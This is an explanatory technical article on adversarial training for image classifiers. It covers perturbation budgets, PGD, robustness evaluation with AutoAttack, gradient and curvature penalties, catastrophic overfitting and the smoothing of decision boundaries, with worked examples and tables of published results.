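# How adversarial training changes the functions that neural networks learn

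## What does adversarial training ask of a network, and why is it called a prior?

Adversarial training trains neural networks, especially image classifiers, to make the same predictions when someone changes their inputs slightly. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels on a set of example images. Adversarial training does the same, but before each adjustment an algorithm alters the images, within a fixed limit, to make the predictions as wrong as possible.

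An adversarially trained network computes a different function from an ordinarily trained one. Its class boundaries are in different places, it relies on different image features, and it usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images. Researchers call adversarial training a prior because it makes learning more likely to produce some functions than others that would fit the same examples.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

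Adversarial training goes back to a finding in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took networks that classified images well and searched for the smallest change to each image that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded with every image they tried. On AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, the changes were too small to see, and the network labelled a whole column of altered pictures "ostrich". Such inputs became known as adversarial examples.

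Random noise does much less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Deliberate changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Other networks also misclassified many of the altered digits, including some networks trained on a separate half of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

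Szegedy and colleagues described the problem as the failure of a "smoothness prior", the assumption that any image very close to a training image will get the same label. The assumption is sound for pictures, since an invisible change does not alter what a picture shows, but deep networks turned out not to satisfy it.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, not too erratic as others had suspected. In a nearly linear network, thousands of tiny changes that each push the output the same way add up to a large one. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one step, which made it practical to train on altered images. This training reduced one digit classifier's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random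 noise of the same size instead, the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%. The benefit came from training on the worst change, which random noise almost never produces.

### Budgets, boundaries and margins

An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is a small change to an input x, chosen to make the network's answer as wrong as possible. The size of the change is measured with a norm. The l2 norm is the length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares), while the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest size allowed. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual l-infinity budget is 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

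Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A standard model is a network produced by ordinary training, and a robust model is one produced by adversarial training.

Both kinds of training lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores favour wrong classes. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss changes as each weight or pixel changes. Training uses the gradient over the weights to improve the network, and an attacker can use the gradient over the pixels to find changes to an image that raise the loss.

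A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to another, and an input's margin is its distance to the nearest part of that boundary. "Margin" can also refer to the output scores, where it means the lead of the right class over its closest rival. The function's steepness connects the two margins. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input, so a small constant means a smooth function. If the right class leads by m and that lead has Lipschitz constant K, the boundary can be no closer to the input than m/K. A classifier can therefore increase the distance by widening the lead or flattening the function.

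### The min-max objective and one step of training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average of the loss L(θ, x, y) over examples x with labels y. The version of adversarial training that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who replaced the loss at each example by the worst loss within the budget:

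**minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]**

Abraham Wald studied worst-case problems of this type in statistics in the 1940s. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the objective is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget makes the network misclassify those examples, regardless of the attack method.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. For a CIFAR-10 training image with a budget of 8, the algorithm first moves the image to a random point within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss over the pixels and shifts every pixel by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss. If this puts a pixel more than 8 from its original value, the projection moves it back to the limit. For example, a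 pixel that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so if the random start put it at 105 and two steps raised it to 109, the projection would return it to 108. The algorithm takes seven such steps, projecting after each one.

The weights stay fixed until the attack is finished. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered image and the original label, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The network will have changed by the next time it trains on the same image, so the algorithm runs the attack again from scratch. Each update takes eight gradient computations instead of one.

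This might not work, because the worst perturbation shifts whenever the weights do, and the update doesn't account for that. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact, descending the gradient at the worst input lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks meet neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. The worst-case loss fell steadily during training, and when they ran the attack on single images from 100,000 random starting points, the end points lay far apart but had nearly the same loss. That suggests that one run of PGD does about as well as any other gradient-based search, though it doesn't rule out a rare, much worse point that such searches miss.

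A poor approximation of the maximum can ruin the method. Mądry and colleagues trained three copies of one wide network on CIFAR-10, each in a different way, and then attacked them with a budget of 8. The figures below are the networks' accuracies.

| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On one-step perturbations | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
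| On PGD perturbations | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The middle network did better on attacked images than on clean ones, but only when the attack was the one used in its training. It had learned to recognise a narrow family of perturbations and had no resistance to attacks that searched for perturbations more effectively.

### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

The last row of the table gives three robust accuracies for a single network, and none of them is the true value. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the true value as the share of inputs whose smallest fooling perturbation is larger than ε, which is the share of correctly classified inputs with a margin above ε. An attack that finds a fooling perturbation within ε shows that the network is not robust on that input, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Measured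 robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can make any network look robust.

A network can defeat gradient-based attacks without being robust, by giving them no usable gradient. This is called gradient masking, and it misled researchers for some years. Multiplying all the output scores by a large constant is enough to cause it. The network's answers stay the same, but the probability of the right class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

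Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a common test, AutoAttack, to catch such failures. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as lost if any of them succeeds:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- the same algorithm with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect
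- an attack that looks for the smallest fooling change, where PGD looks for the worst change of a given size
- a random search that uses no gradients

One CIFAR-10 defence had 81.3% accuracy on clean images. The first of AutoAttack's four attacks lowered this only to 79.7%, but the four together lowered it to 40.2%. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points. The drop was much smaller for adversarially trained models. Robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group released fell from the reported 47.0% to 44.0%.

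Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. It remains the basis of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. Scionis and colleagues object that it provides no way to tell how far its estimate of robust accuracy is above the true value. Their own collections of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on most of their held-out models. They also found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under l2 budgets other than the usual one.

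Occasionally a proof supplies the missing lower bound. One digit classifier still labeled 93.96% of the test digits correctly under AutoAttack, and a verification method had proved that at least 93.32% were safe, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Most of the networks in later chapters have only the upper bound.

### The linear case, worked exactly

No search is necessary for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues used this case to show what adversarial training does to the weights. Suppose there are two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total, w·x + b. The score margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the output is correct.

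A perturbation δ changes the score margin by y(w·δ). Under an l-infinity budget each input can move by up to ε independently of the others, so the worst choice moves every one of them by the full ε in the harmful direction. Input i then takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin, and the total is exact:

**worst-case score margin = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … )**

Suppose one input has a weight of 1, a hundred others have weights of 0.1, and ε is 0.1. An attack can reduce the margin by 0.1 through the strong input and by only 0.01 through each weak one, but by 1.0 through all the weak inputs together. If each weak input typically has a value of 0.05 in the direction of the right label, the hundred add 0.5 to the clean margin but an attack can take away 1.0, so the classifier would be safer without them. Ordinary training provides no incentive to drop them, because they help on clean data.

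Random noise has little effect on the same classifier. If every input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the margin typically shifts by about 0.14, while the attack reduces it by 1.1. The difference between the two effects grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under an adversarial perturbation of 0.25 per pixel.

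Robustness is always defined relative to a particular set of changes, so the choice of norm affects the result. Under an l2 budget, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the length of the weight vector, here 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. The strong input accounts for half of that drop, and the hundred weak inputs together account for the other half. So an l-infinity budget heavily penalizes spreading the evidence over many small weights, while an l2 budget does not.

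The formula resembles an L1 penalty, which adds λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) to the loss, for some fixed λ, to keep weights small. In adversarial training, the sum of absolute weights instead appears inside the loss, where it reduces the margin. The usual loss for this classifier, log(1 + e^−margin), flattens out as the margin grows, so the pressure to shrink the weights fades. This pressure, measured as the slope of the loss with respect to the sum of absolute weights, is 0.5ε for an example with a worst-case margin of 0 and under 0.01ε for one with a worst-case margin of 5. With an L1 penalty, the pressure stays at λ however well the classifier does.

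Goodfellow and colleagues saw the practical consequence when they trained a deeper network to classify digits. The network trained well against perturbations of 0.25, but an L1 penalty on its first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left it stuck at over 5% error on its training data. The adversarial penalty shrinks only if the classifier can reach a good margin. If a classifier already underfits its data, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

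Because the penalty is inside the loss, it also affects geometry more than the size of the weights. Doubling all the weights doubles both the score margin and the amount the attack can subtract from it. The l-infinity distance from the input to the decision boundary stays the same, because it is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example that sum is 11, so an input with a score margin of 1.0 lies about 0.09 from the boundary. This is slightly less than the 0.1 by which the attacker can move the input, and rescaling the weights doesn't change it.

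### In what sense this is a prior

Training data alone never determine a function. Three yes-or-no features give eight possible inputs and 256 possible two-class classifiers. Labelling five of those inputs still leaves eight classifiers that fit the labels perfectly but disagree about the other three inputs. With images, too many classifiers fit the data to count, so something other than the data has to determine which one training produces. In *Prior Information and Generalized Questions*, Lemm (1996) made the usual distinction between two sources of information in learning, training examples and prior information, and gave a smoothness constraint as an instance of the second.

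In this broad sense, a prior is anything in the training setup that makes some functions more likely to be learned than others that fit the data equally well. Adversarial training is such a prior because it can favor one of two classifiers that have the same loss on clean data. Suppose one linear classifier uses only the strong input from the example above, another uses only the hundred weak inputs, and both have a score margin of exactly 1.0 on every training example. Both then have an ordinary loss of 0.31. With an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the first classifier's margin falls to 0.9 and its loss rises to 0.34, while the second's margin falls to 0 and its loss rises to 0.69.

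The term "prior" comes from Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), whose *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* described robustness as "a prior on the features that can be learned by a model". Until then, most researchers had treated robustness as a security issue. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with the convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks, whose design assumes that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. Adversarial training uses the training objective, rather than the network's architecture, to build in a different assumption, that changes too small for people to notice should not matter. This is roughly the smoothness prior that Szegedy and colleagues had found missing in 2013.

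The word "prior" can mislead in two ways. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over functions, fixed before any data arrive. An L1 penalty corresponds to a prior in which the weights follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The adversarial penalty has no corresponding prior, because its effect on the weights depends on how well the network already fits each training example. The penalty can also do more than choose between functions that fit the data equally well. In the table above, PGD training produced a network that fits clean images worse than the ordinary one, so the penalty outweighed some of the evidence in the data.

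The other problem is that the objective only includes the loss at points within ε of a training example, so two functions that agree in those small regions score the same, even if one of them varies wildly elsewhere. Yet Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training changed their networks' internal representations far outside those regions, even for kinds of image that were not in the training data. Presumably this is because the same weights compute the function everywhere, and weights that keep it steady around a million training images can't easily make it vary wildly nearby. In a linear classifier, the constraint applies everywhere because a single set of weights fixes the slope at every input, but a deep network has much more freedom to be flat around its training images and steep elsewhere.

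## How does training against perturbations penalise steep and curved functions?

A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, which is why its worst-case loss has an exact formula. A deep network's slope changes from one input to the next, so it has no such formula. For small perturbation budgets, though, adversarial training is well approximated by ordinary training plus a penalty. The penalty is mostly on how steeply the loss rises around each training example and, as the budget grows, also on how sharply the loss bends.

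### The penalty on slope

Over a short enough distance, any smooth function is nearly a straight line. Write g for the gradient of the loss over the input's pixels. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g·δ, which is each pixel's slope times its change, added up. The attacker chooses δ to make this sum as large as the budget allows, so

**worst-case loss ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖∗**

Here ‖g‖∗ is the dual norm of the gradient, the largest rise in the loss that a perturbation of size 1 can cause if the loss is linear with gradient g. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues derived this result in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) and worked out the dual norm for each kind of attack. The table applies the result to two functions of two pixels, one with slopes 3 and 4 and the other with slopes 5 and 0.

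| What the budget limits | Dual norm of the gradient | Slopes 3 and 4 | Slopes 5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the change (l2) | Length | 5 | 5 |
| Largest change to a pixel (l-infinity) | Sum of absolute slopes | 7 | 5 |
| Sum of all the changes (l1) | Largest absolute slope | 4 | 5 |

Training against l2 attacks penalises the two functions equally. As in the linear case, training against l-infinity attacks favours the second, which depends on a single pixel. An l1 attacker spends the whole perturbation budget on the pixel to which the function is most sensitive, so l1 training favours functions that spread their dependence across many pixels.

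These penalties can also be applied directly, without an attacker. The l2 version is the same as double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) found on CIFAR-10 that penalising the sum of absolute slopes tended to protect better against an l-infinity attack than penalising the gradient's length, as the table would suggest. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) replaces the hard limit on the perturbation with a penalty on it. Each choice of that penalty corresponds to a different penalty on the gradient, so the options extend beyond the standard norms.

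The penalty is large from the start of training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in most standard architectures with random initial weights, the sum of absolute slopes grows as the square root of the number of pixels. An image 224 pixels wide has 49 times as many pixels as one 32 pixels wide, so its initial penalty is about seven times as large for the same l-infinity budget.

### The penalty on curvature

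The straight-line approximation gets worse as the budget grows. The next term in the expansion is ½δᵀHδ, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix that describes how the gradient itself changes from place to place. Under an l2 budget, the slope and the curvature together can raise the loss by at most

**ε‖g‖ + ½ε²ν**

where ν is the strongest upward bend in any direction (the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed positive). The loss rises by this full amount when the gradient points in the direction of the strongest bend. Doubling the budget doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so curvature matters more at larger budgets. Downward bends don't add to the penalty, since they make the loss rise more slowly than the slope predicts.

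Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, turned this into a bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input. Let c be the amount by which the loss can rise before the network's answer changes. If the quadratic approximation holds, the distance is at least

**(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)**

When c and ‖g‖ both equal 1, the guaranteed distance falls from 1 with no curvature to 0.5 with a curvature of 4 and 0.33 with a curvature of 12, although the slope at the image is the same in all three cases.

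Penalising curvature does not contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, because their argument was about straight lines with steep slopes. A loss that is shallow at an image is safe if it also stays straight nearby, but not if it bends upwards.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it by training networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network) trained this way reached 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. They call the two methods comparable, but the seven-point gap suggests that curvature accounts for much but not all of the effect.

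### Why the pressure falls on examples near the boundary

The penalty depends on the gradient of the loss, which is not the same as the gradient of the scores. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^−m), where m is the right class's lead. By the chain rule, the penalty at an example is

**ε × 1/(1 + e^m) × (dual norm of the gradient of m)**

The middle factor shrinks as the lead grows, so the penalty fades as it does in the linear case. If two examples have equally steep scores, one that the network barely gets right contributes about 75 times as much to the penalty as one with a lead of 5. Training therefore mostly flattens the function, or widens the lead, around examples close to the decision boundary.

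However, an example with a large lead avoids the pressure of adversarial training only if that lead would remain after the attack. Suppose the lead is 5 but the scores are so steep that a perturbation within the budget can take away 10. The clean loss is 0.007 and the first-order formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.07, but the true worst-case loss is 5.0, because the perturbation moves the input well past the boundary. Full adversarial training puts heavy pressure on such an example, while a penalty on the gradient at the clean image puts almost none.

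The penalty also applies only at training examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found very different gradient norms on training and test images, and suggest that away from the training set the gradients may again become more like those of an untrained network.

### Adversarial training as a local limit on amplification

A classifier with ten classes has ten scores, each with its own gradient. These gradients are the rows of the Jacobian J, a matrix that converts a small change in the input into a change in the scores. An operator norm of J is the largest change in the scores that an input change of size 1 can produce. If size means Euclidean length for both changes, this norm is J's largest singular value.

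Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that one version of adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm of the network's Jacobian, J, at every training example. Their networks use ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged, so each network is exactly linear within small cells of the input space. Inside a cell, each step of a PGD attack multiplies the current perturbation by J, which gives the change in the scores, and then multiplies the result by J's transpose, which maps it back to pixels. Repeating those two multiplications is the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's largest singular value, which here is the operator norm. The weight update then reduces that norm.

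The theorem has three conditions: all perturbations within the budget must stay inside one linear cell, the attack's step size must grow without limit, and the attack must maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed scores instead of the usual classification loss. The last condition matters for the argument above because the distance between scores doesn't depend on the label, so the penalty doesn't shrink as the network becomes confident. The first condition seems to matter less in practice. Roth and colleagues found that the Jacobian of an adversarially trained network stays nearly constant out to the training budget, even though the perturbation crosses many cells.

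They also compared this local penalty with a global one, which limits the largest singular value of each layer's weights. The global penalty restricts steepness everywhere, including the empty regions between classes where a good classifier's output has to change quickly. When the penalty strengths were set to match adversarial training's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the local penalty also matched its robustness, while the global penalty gave little robustness. Adversarial training also enlarged the linear cells around test images but left those around random-noise inputs unchanged, so by this measure the constraint doesn't extend to inputs that look nothing like the data.

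### Catastrophic overfitting

This assumes that the attack finds a perturbation close to the worst one. The fast gradient sign method computes the slope once, at the image, and takes a single step of size ε. Training can lower the loss at the end of that step by flattening the whole region, as intended, or by curving the loss surface so that the loss is low there but high along the way. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at an image, rises to 3 halfway along the step and falls back to 0.1 at the end. The network appears robust because the attack only tests the end point, but an attacker who stops halfway succeeds.

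*Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) observed it while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks and a budget of 8. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass.

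Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure even in a network with one layer and four filters. One of the filters had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, give an inequality that shows where the penalty leaks. For any perturbation within the budget,

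**change in loss ≤ |g·δ| + γ**

where γ is the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and its straight-line prediction. A network can have a small first term and a huge γ. When Qin and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with one or two attack steps, γ was around 10. With four or more steps it was around 0.1. An attack that recomputes the gradient along the way can follow a bend, so bending the surface no longer lowers the training loss.

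The other remedy is to penalise curvature directly. Qin and colleagues searched for the perturbation where the straight-line prediction was least accurate, then penalised both terms of the inequality there. On CIFAR-10, their network's accuracy fell from 54.2% under a weak attack to 51.1% under the strongest one they tried. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network of the same design fell from 56.8% to 48.8%, so some of its apparent robustness came from curvature that hindered the weak attack. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, their method trained a robust network five times faster than adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's simpler method, GradAlign, keeps the single-step attack and adds a penalty for low gradient alignment. This prevented the collapse even at a budget of 32, but training took about three times as long as with the single-step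 attack alone.

Penalising the gradient only at clean images may give a smooth network much of the robustness of adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) used this penalty on ImageNet and reached 52% robust accuracy, against 56% for three-step adversarial training, with 60% of the computation. Roth and colleagues had argued that such penalties could not protect against multi-step attacks. The newer result depends on replacing ReLUs with smooth units, presumably because a ReLU network's slope can change abruptly just outside the linear region containing the image, where the penalty has no effect.

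### What recent work adds

Researchers still disagree about why single-step training collapses. Adding a random shift before the step delays the collapse, and the original explanation was that the shift gives the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that shortening the step from 8 to 7 without the shift worked about as well (45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with the shift). They concluded that the shift helps by making perturbations shorter, which keeps them where the straight-line approximation holds.

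Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, return to variety as part of the explanation. They attacked a collapsed network with single steps of many lengths and found that accuracy dropped sharply for steps of 2 but stayed high for steps of 6. The network had fitted step lengths close to the fixed one used in training, which they call epsilon overfitting. Their method draws step lengths at random and shortens them when the loss starts to curve. It detects the curvature by comparing the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the perturbed image. Training already computes both, so the check adds almost no computation. In one run, this signal began to fall about 50 batches before the single-step and PGD accuracies separated. The two accounts are compatible if the underlying problem is that the network can predict where the attack will land, since either a better search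 or varied step lengths would prevent that.

Training doesn't recover after catastrophic overfitting because the training loss is nearly the same for the robust and collapsed weights, so gradient descent does very little to push the weights back. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robustness fell by about three quarters.

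During the collapse, images with the smallest lead for the right class tended to lose their robustness first, and a second training run largely repeated the order. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. The reset works only alongside extra penalties on the difference between clean and perturbed scores, because the average eventually drifts too in plain single-step training.

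Two other papers look at what a collapsed network relies on. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the training perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that a network learns to respond to. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network almost entirely stops using features that several classes share.

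### The boundary and its perimeter

Accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary an input falls, not on the slope or curvature of the loss. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary, so the approximations above give no information. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) gives an exact result for this case.

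Let A be the region that a two-class classifier labels 1. An attacker can cause an error at a point in two situations: the classifier already gets the point wrong, or it gets the point right but the other side of the boundary is less than ε away. Adding up the two groups gives

**error under attack = ordinary error + ε × Per(A)**

where ε × Per(A) is the share of the data in the second group. These points lie in a strip along the boundary, ε wide on each side. For small ε, the strip's share of the data is roughly ε times the boundary's length, weighted by how dense the data are along it, so Per(A) behaves like a perimeter. Boundary that runs through empty space costs nothing. The formula holds for every ε, every data distribution and every way of measuring distance.

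To illustrate the effect, suppose points are spread evenly over a plane, with class 1 inside a circle of radius 3 and class 0 outside it. The perturbation budget is 1. The table shows the area of errors for three classifiers, in multiples of π.

| Island the classifier draws | Wrong without an attack | Right, but within the attacker's reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Radius 3 (the true one) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
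| Radius 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Drawing the true island removes 9 units of ordinary error but adds 12 units of perimeter cost, so under attack it is worse than ignoring the island. The best choice is an island whose radius is smaller than the true radius by exactly the budget. If the true radius is less than 2, twice the budget, the best classifier draws no island at all. Thin spikes are limited in a similar way. In a spike narrower than 2ε, every point is within ε of an edge, so an attacker can push any of them across it, and the spike also exposes the correctly classified points on either side to attack.

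Adversarial training also rounds corners in the decision boundary, often over a distance much larger than the budget ε. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) considers a corner where the classes mix gradually, so that mistakes close to the ideal boundary add little error. Cutting the corner back by a distance r reduces the perimeter penalty by order εr and adds ordinary error of order r³. The two balance when r is about √ε, so a budget of 0.01 rounds the corner over a distance of about 0.1.

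The attack norm affects the boundary much as it affects the gradient. Under an l-infinity budget in two dimensions, the strip along a diagonal boundary is √2 times as wide as one along a horizontal or vertical boundary, so adversarial training penalises each unit of diagonal length more. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows an example in which ordinary training produces a boundary that oscillates wildly through a region of ambiguous data, while adversarial training produces one with stretches parallel to the axes.

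Bungert and colleagues also proved that when perturbations are measured by ordinary (l2) distance, at least one optimal classifier always has a smooth boundary, even if the data come from a finite sample or the best ordinary classifier has a jagged boundary. Their proof allows the classifier to be any region. A real network can represent only some regions and trains on a smooth loss, so the theorem describes the direction in which training pushes the boundary more than the boundary that a training run produces. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends the idea to classifiers learned from limited data and shows that their excess error under attack is comparable to their ordinary excess error plus a measure of how exposed the boundary is.

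The perimeter term also links adversarial training to mean curvature flow, in which each point on a curve moves inwards at a speed proportional to the curvature there. This is the quickest way to shorten a curve. Bulges recede, dents fill in and small closed loops shrink to nothing. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, proved that a modified form of adversarial training follows a weighted version of this flow as the budget goes to zero, with the boundary also drifting towards places where data are sparse. Their scheme starts from the best ordinary classifier and makes many small corrections, each against an attacker with a tiny budget. It also gives more weight to errors far from the current boundary; without that weighting, a smooth boundary would not move at all. Time in this flow corresponds to the attacker's accumulated budget,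 so a larger total budget smooths the boundary further.

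## Do measured decision boundaries become smoother?

In theory, adversarial training should push decision boundaries away from the data and flatten them. This is hard to check on a real network because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked at two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of a ResNet-18 before and after some extra training on adversarial examples. After the training, the slices showed larger regions with flatter edges, and the loss around 100 test images curved much less. Under attacks with a perturbation budget of 4, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% with one step and 0.2% with 20 steps. After the extra training, it was 61.0% and 56.9%. The additional steps gained the attacker little because each one recomputes the slope of the loss, which now hardly changed between steps.

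However, the loss can curve differently from the decision boundary, and a two-dimensional slice shows only two of the thousands of input directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary itself in many directions around each image. They compared standard and robust versions of two CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70.

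### How far away the boundary is

For each test image, an optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer while keeping every pixel in its valid range. It then repeated the search until it had 50 perturbations, with each new one required to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first perturbation points to the nearest part of the decision boundary, and each later one points to the nearest part in the remaining directions. Any search can miss a shorter perturbation, so the measured distances to the boundary are upper bounds.

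The sample was 100 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy after perturbations of different lengths (l2, with pixel values from 0 to 1) in the first and tenth directions. The robust version was trained with a budget of 0.5.

| Length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Robust, 1st direction | Robust, 10th direction |
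|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary several times farther from the images. The standard network was fragile in many directions. Even in the tenth direction, a perturbation of 0.25 caused it to misclassify about nine images in ten. This contradicts an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets.

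To check whether the boundary was far away between the measured directions, Paiton and colleagues searched for it along 100 random mixtures of those directions for each image. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, except in a few cases where the boundary receded sharply between two of them. The distance varied less in the robust network. These results leave out mixtures that reached the edge of the valid pixel range before the boundary, which happened in up to 60% of cases for the standard network and 40% for the robust one.

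### How curved it is

The boundary between two classes is where their scores are equal. Its shape around any point depends on how the difference between the scores changes there, and is described by 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. Each curvature is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in that direction, so a flat direction has a curvature of 0. Calculating the curvatures requires second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues replaced the networks' ReLUs with a smooth unit, which barely affected accuracy. They measured curvature at ten boundary points for each of 50 of the images.

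The robust network's boundaries were flatter than the standard network's. The difference was largest in the directions in which the boundary was nearest, where the standard network's boundary curved most. In random directions, both boundaries curved less and the difference was much smaller. Adversarial training also flattened the boundary between pairs of ordinary test images, but less than it flattened the boundary close to an image. This fits the theory, in which training penalises only the parts of the boundary that an attacker can reach from the data.

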